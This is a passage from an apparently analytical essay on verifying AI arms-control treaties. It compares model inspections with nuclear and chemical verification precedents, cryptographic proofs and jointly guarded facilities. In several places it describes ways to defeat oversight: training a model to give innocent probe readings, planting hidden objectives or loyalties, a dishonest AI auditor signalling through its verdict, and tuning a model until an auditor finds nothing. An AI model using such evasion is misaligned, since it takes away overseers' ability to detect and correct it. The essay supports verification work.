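| Prompts in, answers out (black-box) | Answers for training a copy; weaknesses found by trial and error; memorised text |
| Scores for each possible next word | Better material for a copy; the number of activations in the last layer |
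| Activations | Part of the architecture; still richer material for a copy |
| Weights and gradients, used on the developer's machines | Most of the architecture; efficient ways to attack the model; the weights, if somebody smuggles them out |
| Permission to retrain, and earlier checkpoints | Training methods; knowledge that the model normally withholds |
| Training data, code and records of use | Training methods; government and military data |
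| A copy of the weights | The model itself, and whatever a rival can learn from it with unlimited time |

### What the inspecting state gives away

The inspectors also risk revealing secrets. To find out whether a model could help a weapons programme, they would want to ask about the steps their own experts know are difficult. Public research questions deliberately avoid these steps. If the model runs on the inspected state's computers, that state can record every question. Its scientists would learn what the other side considers important from a list of 500 questions on warhead design, and they would learn the answers from the marking scheme.

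Inspectors could ask only harmless questions, but then a safe model and a dangerous one might look the same. Two nuclear powers might accept sensitive questions on nuclear subjects, since each already has its own experts. But a question about an unfamiliar biological weapons technique could teach the other side something new.

The tools for reading a model are also sensitive because an inspected state that learns which layer a probe reads and what it responds to can train its next model to give an innocent reading. Acting on an intelligence tip carries a similar risk, since inspectors who arrive and immediately test one obscure phrase probably reveal that they have a source inside the developer. Political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have described this dilemma in other kinds of agreements, where evidence that exposes one violation can make the next harder to detect.

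Inspectors might also want help from a powerful AI system, since AI agents already do much of the auditing in experiments. Installing their own frontier model in the inspected state's data centre would put its weights at risk of theft. If the inspectors keep the model at home, they have to send it the material they collect, which the inspected state may forbid.

### Why agreements with inspections are rare

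These risks are an example of a general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states keep paying for arms races, even when agreements could leave both sides better off, because the access that shows compliance also reveals things a rival could use against them. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. They consider this incomplete, because a state could open its territory to inspectors and show that it is complying.

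In their formal model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. Let τ be the chance that the watching state detects secret arming. If τ is too low, cheating is worth the risk, so an agreement needs some minimum, τ_min. But greater openness also teaches the watching state things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Above some maximum, τ_max, it would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If spying from outside isn't enough, an agreement is possible only when

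> τ_min ≤ τ_max

When inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, the upper limit disappears. Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement is then always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

A simpler calculation than theirs gives a rough minimum for τ, the chance of detection. If a state gains G from cheating undetected and loses L when caught, cheating stops being worthwhile once τ reaches G / (G + L). That threshold is 25% if the loss is three times the gain and 50% if the two are equal.

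Weapons inspections in Iraq show how dangerous access can be for the inspected state. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. The Iraqi office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal serious work. Inspectors needed access to both, as would anyone planning a coup. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, but by 1996 Iraq was hiding how to reach Saddam rather than a weapons programme.

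A state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Limits on battleships were easier to agree on because spies could see the ships under construction, which made inspectors unnecessary. Like Britain, a government whose AI is less capable than its rivals believe might refuse inspection even if its model complied with the treaty.

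The balance between verification and secrecy can improve. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors could visit Soviet missile sites at any time, then decided it couldn't accept such visits to its own sites. The two countries later agreed on much narrower inspections for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after both concluded that these would expose little of military value.

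For AI models, extra access doesn't reliably improve detection. If the AuditBench results hold for frontier models, a state that granted white-box instead of black-box access would expose much more while raising τ very little. Searching the training data and briefly retraining the model have looked more promising. Neither requires giving inspectors a copy of the weights, so handing them over, the most dangerous concession, is probably not the most useful. But access to the training data would expose the state's methods and perhaps government documents.

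### Missiles, microbes and models

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. They ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors need a closer look. If the technology is everywhere, a closer look reveals more unrelated secrets. They assessed 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time:

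| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements, with few obstacles to checking them | Warships and aircraft: agreements that avoid inspections or limit them tightly |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

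Missiles were once hard to check. In 1964, talks on freezing their numbers failed partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and used well-known launch centres. American intelligence could distinguish the two from outside, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

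By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no standing inspection system, partly because the organisms are microscopic and the equipment is ordinary. Daley writes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to any weapon. Daley also cites political causes, including disputes over export controls and defensive research.

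The same frontier model may write software for a bank, help design a drug and advise an army, so inspectors who study its weights learn something about all three. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges. They expect that inspectors will need access to the inner workings of AI systems, and that states will refuse it for fear of exposing other military and commercial secrets.

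Inspection is harder to accept when the inspected technology has many uses, as the nuclear example shows. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use visits to civilian nuclear plants for industrial espionage. They could still accept inspections, because a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces and the visits would reassure Moscow. A state might likewise accept inspection of an AI model built for one job, but the clauses on hidden objectives and weapons knowledge are aimed at general models.

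"Insurmountable" may be too strong. A technology can move between categories, as missiles did, and better inspection methods could reveal less. Domestic politics also changes what states will accept. According to New Books Network's page on *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's more recent book argues that uncertainty caused by political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries.

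Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could limit how they use AI instead of which systems they possess. Other states could then watch for harmful actions without looking inside a model. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that nobody could respond until after the damage was done. That would be too late if a model had a hidden objective that appeared only in a crisis.

### What developers have let outsiders see

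The amount of access developers have given outsiders suggests how much they think they lose by granting it. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for behaviour such as flattering users and helping them commit crimes. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side. Anthropic's team tested public models through OpenAI's API. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models, but Anthropic's team couldn't run any test that needed access to the models' private reasoning.

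Two American companies that wanted to cooperate gave each other slightly more access to their models than paying customers get, but no access to weights or activations. Bowman and colleagues avoided precise comparisons between the two companies' models, partly because they had more access to their own than to OpenAI's. They still found examples, through black-box tests, of models helping simulated users plan attacks.

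Tlaie and Farrell wrote in March 2025 that outside assessments were mostly black-box. They preferred evaluators to work at the developer's site, but thought this was not yet feasible. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release, but under agreements that developers entered voluntarily with friendly governments.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a much more open arrangement. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it would place an independent evaluator inside the developer with an employee's access, including access to training in progress. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed itself to the idea and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match it. An evaluator with that access would see most of the methods that RAND worries about.

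The offer does not extend to China. In his essay, Amodei also called for blocking chip sales to China, restricting unauthorised distillation and preventing the theft of weights. So the most generous access a leading developer has offered is part of a plan to keep the same secrets from China, the other likely party to a treaty.

Some governments can demand access by law. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, although Zhao says that outside evaluators have no continuing role during development under these rules. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Since many of these models are American, the EU's power is the closer precedent for foreign inspection. But American companies accept it as a condition of selling in Europe, and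 the EU is not a military rival of the United States. An American inspector in China would be asking for at least as much access as Chinese regulators can demand, without the regulators' legal authority or the EU's ability to offer market access in return.

### When the weights are already public

A state that publishes a model's weights has already accepted the first loss and much of the second. RAND says there is no longer any point in securing particular copies of such a model. Anyone can read its activations, search for its weaknesses or train a copy from it. Inspection would still expose the training data, unpublished methods and records of how the government uses the model.

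This should mean that China would give away less under inspection than the United States, as long as China's best models remain open. MacCarthy wrote in July 2026 that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users, but his article is a commentary and he cites no law or official announcement. Zhao, explaining China's rules in September, mentioned no such requirement. He said that releasing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public, the condition that brings a company under the binding rules. The Associated Press also still described China as pursuing worldwide adoption of its open models. The change may be coming, but these accounts don't confirm it.

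If China does close its strongest models, each side will have similar secrets to lose. That could make it easier to agree on equal access, though the access would probably be more limited. Closing the models would also end American researchers' ability to examine many leading Chinese models without permission.

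## Can the inspection be arranged so that only the verdict gets out?

This is probably possible when inspectors have one narrow question that both sides agreed on in advance. A search for a hidden objective is harder to contain, because inspectors have to follow up on whatever they find, and each answer may reveal something the inspected state wants to keep secret. Nuclear negotiators worked for decades on the easier problem of answering a single agreed question.

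### Counting warheads from outside

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a closed SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20. The two sides agreed that inspectors could measure neutrons through the canister wall. The measurements worked because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one.

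*Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team took readings at one base of each type. Its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At later inspections, a canister passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise the Soviet side had to open it. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened regardless of its reading, so a banned missile that passed the radiation check could still be found.

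The measurement was so crude that it needed no extra protection. Both sides recorded the same data, which revealed little beyond the number of warheads. According to Sandia Lab News, the newsletter of the American laboratory that designed the first detectors, inspectors later used the same equipment under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. None of these treaties required anyone to check that a warhead was genuine.

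### Measuring the secret and showing only a pass or fail

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to go further with the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium and uranium from weapons programmes permanently, even while the material was still in a secret form. Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts first looked for an instrument that inspectors could use freely because it could not pick up secrets, but found none.

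The experts turned instead to an information barrier, which lets an instrument measure something secret but releases only an agreed answer. Theirs would have shown a pass or fail on three points: whether the object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade (at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240), and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. They decided against confirming that an object was a warhead or part of one, which would have raised much greater security concerns.

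By November 2001, the two countries had nearly settled a model agreement. But the new Bush and Putin governments were less interested, and the project closed the following year. Its final report found no technical obstacle. Scientists demonstrated a prototype of the instrument in 2009, but neither government ever put the system into practice.

One difficulty is that both sides have to trust the inspection instrument. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper, Glaser, Barak and Goldston separate two requirements, which arms controllers call certification and authentication. Certification assures the host, before an inspection, that the instrument won't reveal secrets. Authentication assures the inspectors that it works as designed and shows real measurements. Authentication is difficult because the instrument usually stays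 with the host between visits.

Modern electronics make both tasks harder. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, point out that a digital barrier would probably contain chips with millions of components, each far too small to show up on an X-ray. They built a barrier from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, that inspectors can X-ray or take apart. It counts neutrons that arrive during time windows agreed in the treaty negotiations and displays the total on a row of lights. The raw signal passes through only 15 of the parts.

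The device could tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a doctored part, and that they have not dealt with the detector, the cables or the neutron source. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has about 80 billion transistors, so a barrier that has to run a language model can't be nearly as simple.

### Agreed properties or a reference item

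The Trilateral Initiative checked attributes, which are properties both sides agree to disclose. Glaser and colleagues note that once the parties set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. If a container needs only four kilograms of plutonium to pass, the host can keep back the rest.

The alternative is to compare each item with a reference item, called a template, that both sides accept as genuine. This can reveal missing plutonium and distinguish one type of warhead from another, but it depends on having a genuine template. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) tested one such method but left open how to obtain a genuine template, which it says would take classified knowledge of where a country's warheads have been. One suggestion is to take the template from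 a deployed weapon that the inspectors pick at random.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording an image of either, and published the full version in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a beam of neutrons shines through the reference warhead onto an array of detectors, and detector i would count rᵢ neutrons. These counts form an image of the warhead's insides, which is secret. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with the negative of that image, so that it starts at N − rᵢ, where N is an agreed total. After the beam has passed through the test item, which lets through tᵢ neutrons, the detector reads

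> N − rᵢ + tᵢ

If the two items match, every detector reads about N, and the inspectors see a blank image. If N is 5,000 and rᵢ is 1,800, the detector starts at 3,200 and ends at 5,000. If the host has removed some plutonium and 2,100 neutrons get through, it ends at 5,300.

A cheating host could load one set of detectors with the negative of the fake warhead. To counter this, the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind which item. The host then escapes detection half the time in one round, and 1 time in 32 over five rounds. Glaser (2015) gives the confidence after five rounds as 95%.

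The 2012 and 2014 results came from simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) then demonstrated the idea in a laboratory, with test objects in place of warheads. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have designed a related protocol that uses deep learning. But no treaty has used a zero-knowledge comparison or an information barrier on warheads.

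For AI models, a benchmark score or a probe reading is an attribute. Comparing a model with a template is easier than comparing a warhead with one, because the parties need only compare fingerprints. Finding a genuine template is harder, though, since nobody has a frontier model known to be free of hidden objectives.

### Covering up everything else

Chemical plants have many secrets unrelated to weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state keep some things hidden from inspectors. Its *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the rules for inspecting a site that another member state considers suspicious. Under what it calls managed access, the inspected state may remove papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It may also have inspectors pick a share of the buildings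 at random instead of entering all of them.

In return, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it covered is unrelated to a violation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep irrelevant material. No inspector may come from the inspected state or the state that asked for the inspection.

An AI treaty could borrow the duty to offer other evidence. A state that refused to let inspectors search its training data, for example, might have to run the inspectors' searches itself in front of them. But the chemical rules are untested. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. (The OPCW is the organisation that carries out inspections under the Convention.)

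### A jointly guarded computing facility

The most direct equivalent for AI is a building that both states guard. The inspected state brings in the weights, both sides check the fingerprint, the tests run on computers inside, and only the agreed result leaves. Cankaya's sealed audit room is one version. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes another, in which the inspected state would bring data that its own computers had already fingerprinted to a neutral data centre.

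Construction, guards and shielding for the inspection facility would cost more than computing, but nobody can price them with much confidence because no such facility exists. A model with a trillion weights would fit in the memory of about 25 H100 chips, and the tests would run at normal speed. Training sparse autoencoders on such a model would take many more chips.

Each side has to trust its own guards and equipment, and both have to trust the building. This suits rival states better than an approach that depends on a single manufacturer. It would fail if either side hid a transmitter in the walls. The inspected state also has to move its most valuable file out of the developer's own buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", but they also argue that physical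 access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Guarding a building is also a more familiar task than securing a chip.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to enforce secrecy in the chip itself, which keeps data encrypted whenever they are outside a protected area so that even the computer's owner can't read them. Before starting, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a private key built in at the factory. Someone far away can check the signed fingerprint, called an attestation, to confirm which program is running.

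Nvidia's recent AI chips have this feature. In published benchmarks on the H100, it slowed language models by less than about 7%, and larger models by close to zero, because most of the delay comes from moving encrypted data on and off the chip. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, and the links between them need encryption too, so the slowdown could be larger.

Confidential computing has already worked between parties who trust each other. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which each could inspect the code before it ran on several organisations' private data.

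Rival states would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is American for most leading chips. China would have to believe that Nvidia had kept no copy of the keys and built in no back door for the US government. The parties would also have to trust whoever physically holds the chip. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.Fail, an attack that reads the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They used it to recover attestation keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD machines, and showed that such keys could undermine Nvidia's protection as well.

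A state with a stolen key could forge a certificate saying that it had run the agreed test on the agreed model when it had run something else. If the chip were in the inspectors' building, they could steal the weights with the same kind of attack. Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough to start with for commercial models, but that relying on it against the United States or China might be "foolhardy". MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still warns that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state.

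### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof needs no trusted chip. The inspected state publishes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the test, and turns the computation into a large set of equations. It then produces a short proof that weights with that fingerprint, given the test inputs, produce the reported result. The inspecting state can check the proof in seconds on its own computer without seeing the weights.

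The obstacle is the time the proofs take. zkLLM, a proof system published in 2024, takes just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself takes about a second. If proving time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion weights would need about 19 hours for each pass, and a test with 10,000 prompts would take 22 years on the same equipment. Newer systems should be faster, and a state could use thousands of machines, but exploring a model this way remains far too slow.

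Proof systems also generally work with whole numbers, so the proof may apply to a rounded copy of the model, which has its own fingerprint. Otherwise, this option should hold up best against a state. Faking a proof would require breaking mathematics that banks and governments already depend on, or finding a mistake in the software. The parties would still have to establish that the fingerprint belongs to the model in use.

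### An auditor that never leaves

The last option is to replace the human inspectors with an AI agent. It would work inside the guarded facility, where it could question the model, read its activations and retrain copies of it. At the end it would report an agreed result, and the two sides would destroy the disks and chips it had used.

Under this arrangement, the inspected state wouldn't have to worry about what inspectors remember, and the inspecting state could use secret tests without showing them to the other side. It would also take little computation compared with cryptographic proofs, since the auditor and the model would both run at full speed.

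The hard part is trusting the auditor. Harack argues that the parties can inspect code down to the byte and prove that it does only its job, which nobody can do with a person. But an AI auditor is mostly weights, which cannot be checked this way. If the inspecting state supplied the auditor, the inspected state could not tell from the weights whether it had instructions to report false violations. An auditor supplied by the inspected state might have been trained to overlook a particular loyalty in the models it examines. Even a jointly trained auditor would have to be checked for hidden objectives, which is the problem the inspection was meant to solve.

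Scher and Thiergart mention using a mutually trusted AI system as an evaluator. They say it could check complicated properties without revealing anything else, but that this depends on favourable developments in AI. Nobody has tried it between rivals.

### Why an audit is harder to seal than a warhead check

Before inspectors arrive for a warhead check, diplomats have already agreed on the question it must answer. The neutron detector distinguished one warhead from three, and Kowitt and colleagues' device counts neutrons in windows fixed by treaty.

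In an interpretability audit, questions depend on earlier answers. When Anthropic's investigator agent noticed signs of an interest in bottled water inside a model, it questioned the model about bottled water. Nobody could have written that question beforehand. If human inspectors outside the facility steer the audit, every answer has to reach them before they can choose the next question.

There is a simple upper limit on what they can learn. If they receive n answers, each with m possible values, the answers contain at most

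> n × log₂ m bits

A bit is the information in one yes or no. The limits for a few arrangements are:

| What leaves the facility | Most it can contain |
|---|---|
| One pass or fail | 1 bit |
| One result of pass, fail or inconclusive | 1.6 bits |
| 20 yes-or-no answers | 20 bits |
| 1,000 probe scores, recorded to 16 bits each | 16,000 bits |
| Activations for training an autoencoder on one layer | About 80 terabytes |

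Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility in a million if each question depends on the last answer. Suppose inspectors want to know how many activations a model has at each layer, and the number is below 16,384. They can ask whether it is above 8,192 and keep halving the range until they have the exact figure after 14 questions, none of which would look alarming in a long audit.

The limit restricts how much information gets out, regardless of its value. One bit may matter a great deal if it reveals whether a model is used by the navy. Kowitt and colleagues faced a similar problem with warheads, since even two neutron counts could reveal something about a warhead's composition. They put a sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness in the beam, which distorts the counts for the reference and the test item equally. Inspectors can compare the two but can't work out what either contains.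 Inspectors of an AI model could likewise learn only whether a probe's score was higher or lower than on a reference model, without seeing the score itself.

### What can be proved without revealing the evidence

Cryptography can prove the result of a fixed computation without revealing the secret inputs. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) shows that there is no general method for doing the same in an open-ended audit when the verdict depends on a judgement or measurement from outside the computation, such as a doctor's opinion of somebody's medical records or a laboratory test on a secret molecule. The paper calls the outside source an oracle.

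The proof uses a table of random zeros and ones with 2^m rows and m columns. Each row stands for a possible secret, such as the structure of a molecule, and each column stands for a laboratory test. A zero means the molecule passed. Someone claims to know a row that is all zeros. A table this size has one such row on average, but about 37% of such tables have none.

A cheat can pick any row, pretend it is all zeros, and send exactly the messages an honest person would. The person checking the claim can expose the cheat only by looking up that row in the real table. To do that, they have to know which row it is, and that is the secret. So a method that reliably catches cheats also reveals the secrets of honest people.

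Chiesa and colleagues extend this to debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue before a judge. They also show that the result holds even if the checker is allowed to learn part of the secret.

The theorem rules out privacy for some checks of this kind, but not necessarily for a particular treaty test. It also doesn't affect audits that are ordinary computations, such as marking a multiple-choice test or calculating a probe's score. Chiesa and colleagues cite earlier systems that carry out such audits on private models and training data. But deciding whether a model's advice on foreign policy shows a secret loyalty takes judgement, and a proof can't include a human judge. In principle it could include an AI judge with fixed weights, which is still a computation, but this would take a great deal of computing power.

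The result no longer applies if the oracle signs each answer cryptographically. Anyone can then check that the answers are genuine, and every such claim has an efficient zero-knowledge proof. The signer could be a person, a laboratory or trusted hardware. But the signer sees the confidential data, and both sides have to trust it to sign only genuine answers and to protect its key. A treaty would therefore need a judge inside the guarded facility with access to data the inspectors may not see.

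### Fixing the test in advance

The parties could address the problem of open-ended audits by agreeing on the prompts, probes, retraining and pass mark before the inspection. The facility would then release one result, and there would be no follow-up questions through which other information could leak.

This approach has the weakness that Glaser and colleagues identified in attributes, since a state that knows the test also knows what it will miss. The inspecting state could reduce this risk by keeping its test secret and depositing a fingerprint of it before seeing the model. The inspected state could then confirm inside the facility that the inspectors hadn't changed the test after the model arrived, without having had the questions to train on beforehand.

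Inspectors still can't follow up on clues during a secret test. The same problem limited several of the internal tools in AuditBench, which ran on a fixed set of general questions. A fixed test for hidden objectives would mostly find the ones its designers had already thought of.

Fixing the test in advance is much less of a drawback when inspectors are checking for weapons-relevant knowledge, because the parties can specify the whole retraining check and the answer fits in one bit.

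### Letting the auditor explore

The other reply is to keep the follow-up questions but confine them to the facility. An automated auditor could ask 10,000 questions there, each depending on the last, and release only a one-word verdict, so at most one bit would still leave per inspection.

This limit holds even if the auditor is dishonest, which suggests that the inspecting state should supply the auditor, since it needs the search to be thorough. The inspected state doesn't have to trust the auditor with its secrets if it trusts the walls to keep them in and the result comes out at a time fixed beforehand, so that the auditor can't signal through the length of the audit. A dishonest auditor could still use its verdict to signal something else, such as whether the model has more than 10,000 activations per layer. It could do this only once per visit, and would often have to make a false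 accusation or let a violation pass to do it.

The inspecting state would have to accept a verdict that it couldn't question. Even with their best tools, the auditing agents in the experiments missed about four in ten planted behaviours. One advantage of an automated auditor is that its owner can run it on hundreds of models with known objectives before the inspection and measure how often it is right. The inspected state would also want to test the auditor, to see how often it raises false alarms. But if that state had a copy of the auditor, it could train its own model until the auditor found nothing.

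The inspected state's main risk is a false accusation, which it would have no way to answer if the auditor reported only "fail". Under the INF procedure, the Soviet side had to open the canister if a reading failed. For a model, the auditor could release the input that triggered the forbidden behaviour along with the verdict, and the inspected state could run that input to check the accusation. A 100-token prompt contains fewer than 2,000 bits, so releasing it would leak little extra information.

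That works for violations that an input can trigger. If the auditor's only evidence is a pattern in the activations, somebody has to look at the pattern to judge it, and by then the facility may have destroyed it. The parties could keep an encrypted record that opens only with a key from each side, but then the rival would have a reason to demand the inspected state's key after every failed inspection.

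## Who would decide what an ambiguous finding means?

The two governments would ultimately decide, because what inspectors find inside a model often fits more than one explanation, and no instrument can determine which is correct. They could make the decision easier by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a violation and how to handle disputes, and by testing both sides' methods on models for which the correct explanation is already known.

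### One component, two explanations

Suppose American inspectors study a Chinese model with a sparse autoencoder and find a feature that is active when the model discusses the United States, most strongly in passages about sanctions, arms sales to Taiwan and American wars. The inspectors label it "hostility to the United States" and report a possible hidden objective. Chinese officials read the same passages, label it "disputes between great powers", and say that any model trained on news coverage would have such a feature.

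Both labels are human guesses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that nobody has a list of correct explanations to check such labels against, and that different labelling models often contradict each other about the same feature. They treat agreement among several labellers as a sign of reliability, as social scientists do when several people classify the same interviews. But they acknowledge that labellers may agree because they share a bias. Chinese officials would raise this objection if all the labellers were American models.

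The Chinese side might train its own autoencoder and report that it contains no such feature, but this would prove little. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers they started from. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, only 30% of the features in one had a close counterpart in the other. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret. The two teams might also disagree about whether a similar feature in the second autoencoder is the same one, because there are several competing ways to match features, as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes.

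The inspectors' next step would be to steer the model, which means strengthening or suppressing a feature to see how the model's answers change. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, after comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to find features that only one of them had. Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. It normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote something close to propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and answered more truthfully when they suppressed it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

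A Chinese official could dispute what this evidence means, even though inspectors could hardly hope for anything clearer. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether anyone deliberately trained these features into the model or they came from the training data. They used an American model, Claude Opus 4.1, to judge how closely the answers followed the Party's line. They also say that most of the features they found in only one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. The Party feature appeared in all five of their training runs, but some narrower pro-China features appeared in only two or three.

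The official could also argue that the feature exists to comply with published Chinese rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Whether it would still count as a hidden objective depends on how the treaty defines the term. He could add that American models have a feature of their own.

Steering results can also be misleading. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. In their example, when researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden change had disturbed other circuits. Language models also partly compensate when researchers remove a component. Suppressing the feature could therefore change nothing even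 if the feature is harmful, or change a lot even if the feature held no objective.

More analysis might not resolve a disagreement between the two sides. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation of what a network was doing, and found that several explanations always fit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that the field has no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful or complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) regards such problems as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. That may be right, but the two governments would have to respond to the finding in the meantime.

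### Three inspections or seven

Governments have had to act on ambiguous evidence before. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. As Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev proposed three visits a year and the United States asked for seven.

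A rough calculation shows what was at stake. Suppose there are 70 unexplained tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. The chance that they visit at least one test is

> 1 − C(60, n) / C(70, n)

where n is the number of visits. Three visits give a 37% chance and seven give 68%. If there is only one secret test, the chances are 4% and 10%. These numbers are invented, and real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors, but better numbers would not have told either government whether 37% was enough.

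According to Daley, the numbers three and seven did not come from technical experts. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. There were other disagreements, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Daley concludes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification that instruments have measurable limits, which narrow the range of reasonable opinion, and that politicians decide within that range. Politicians can also exploit genuine doubts. For example, a state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and said any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Both sides made technical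 claims, but the scientific evidence did not settle how much risk of cheating to accept.

Daley expects the same contest over AI. A senator who opposed an agreement could point out that a state might train its model to fool tools that read activations, which researchers have shown is possible. A supporter could reply, also correctly, that many engineers would have to keep the secret.

His central argument is that the problem feeds on itself. He applies it to an agreement on declaring large training runs, but it fits the disputed feature at least as well:

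1. The American inspectors can't tell whether anyone planted the feature, so they ask to search the training data.
2. The Chinese side refuses, to protect its secrets.
3. The doubt remains, and American critics of the treaty cite the refusal as a reason for suspicion.
4. Washington asks for wider access as the price of staying in the treaty.
5. Beijing sees the new demand as further evidence that the inspections are a cover for spying, and offers less.

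Better software may resolve some of the doubt about an ambiguous finding, but it may also extract more secrets. Coe and Vaynman's model has the same trade-off. Daley adds that domestic opponents can keep raising the standard of proof.

The cycle doesn't always prevent agreement. The parties to the INF Treaty, for example, agreed to narrow inspections. Daley thinks careful design can slow the cycle but not break it.

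It also matters who in each government makes the judgement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026, describes a gap between expertise and authority on both sides. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing frontier models but can't control their release, while the security agencies have authority but are not built to test models. Beijing also lacks an evaluator with clear authority. Technical experts would therefore pass their report on the disputed feature to officials who may see its label without learning how uncertain it is.

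### The other state's inspectors or an international body

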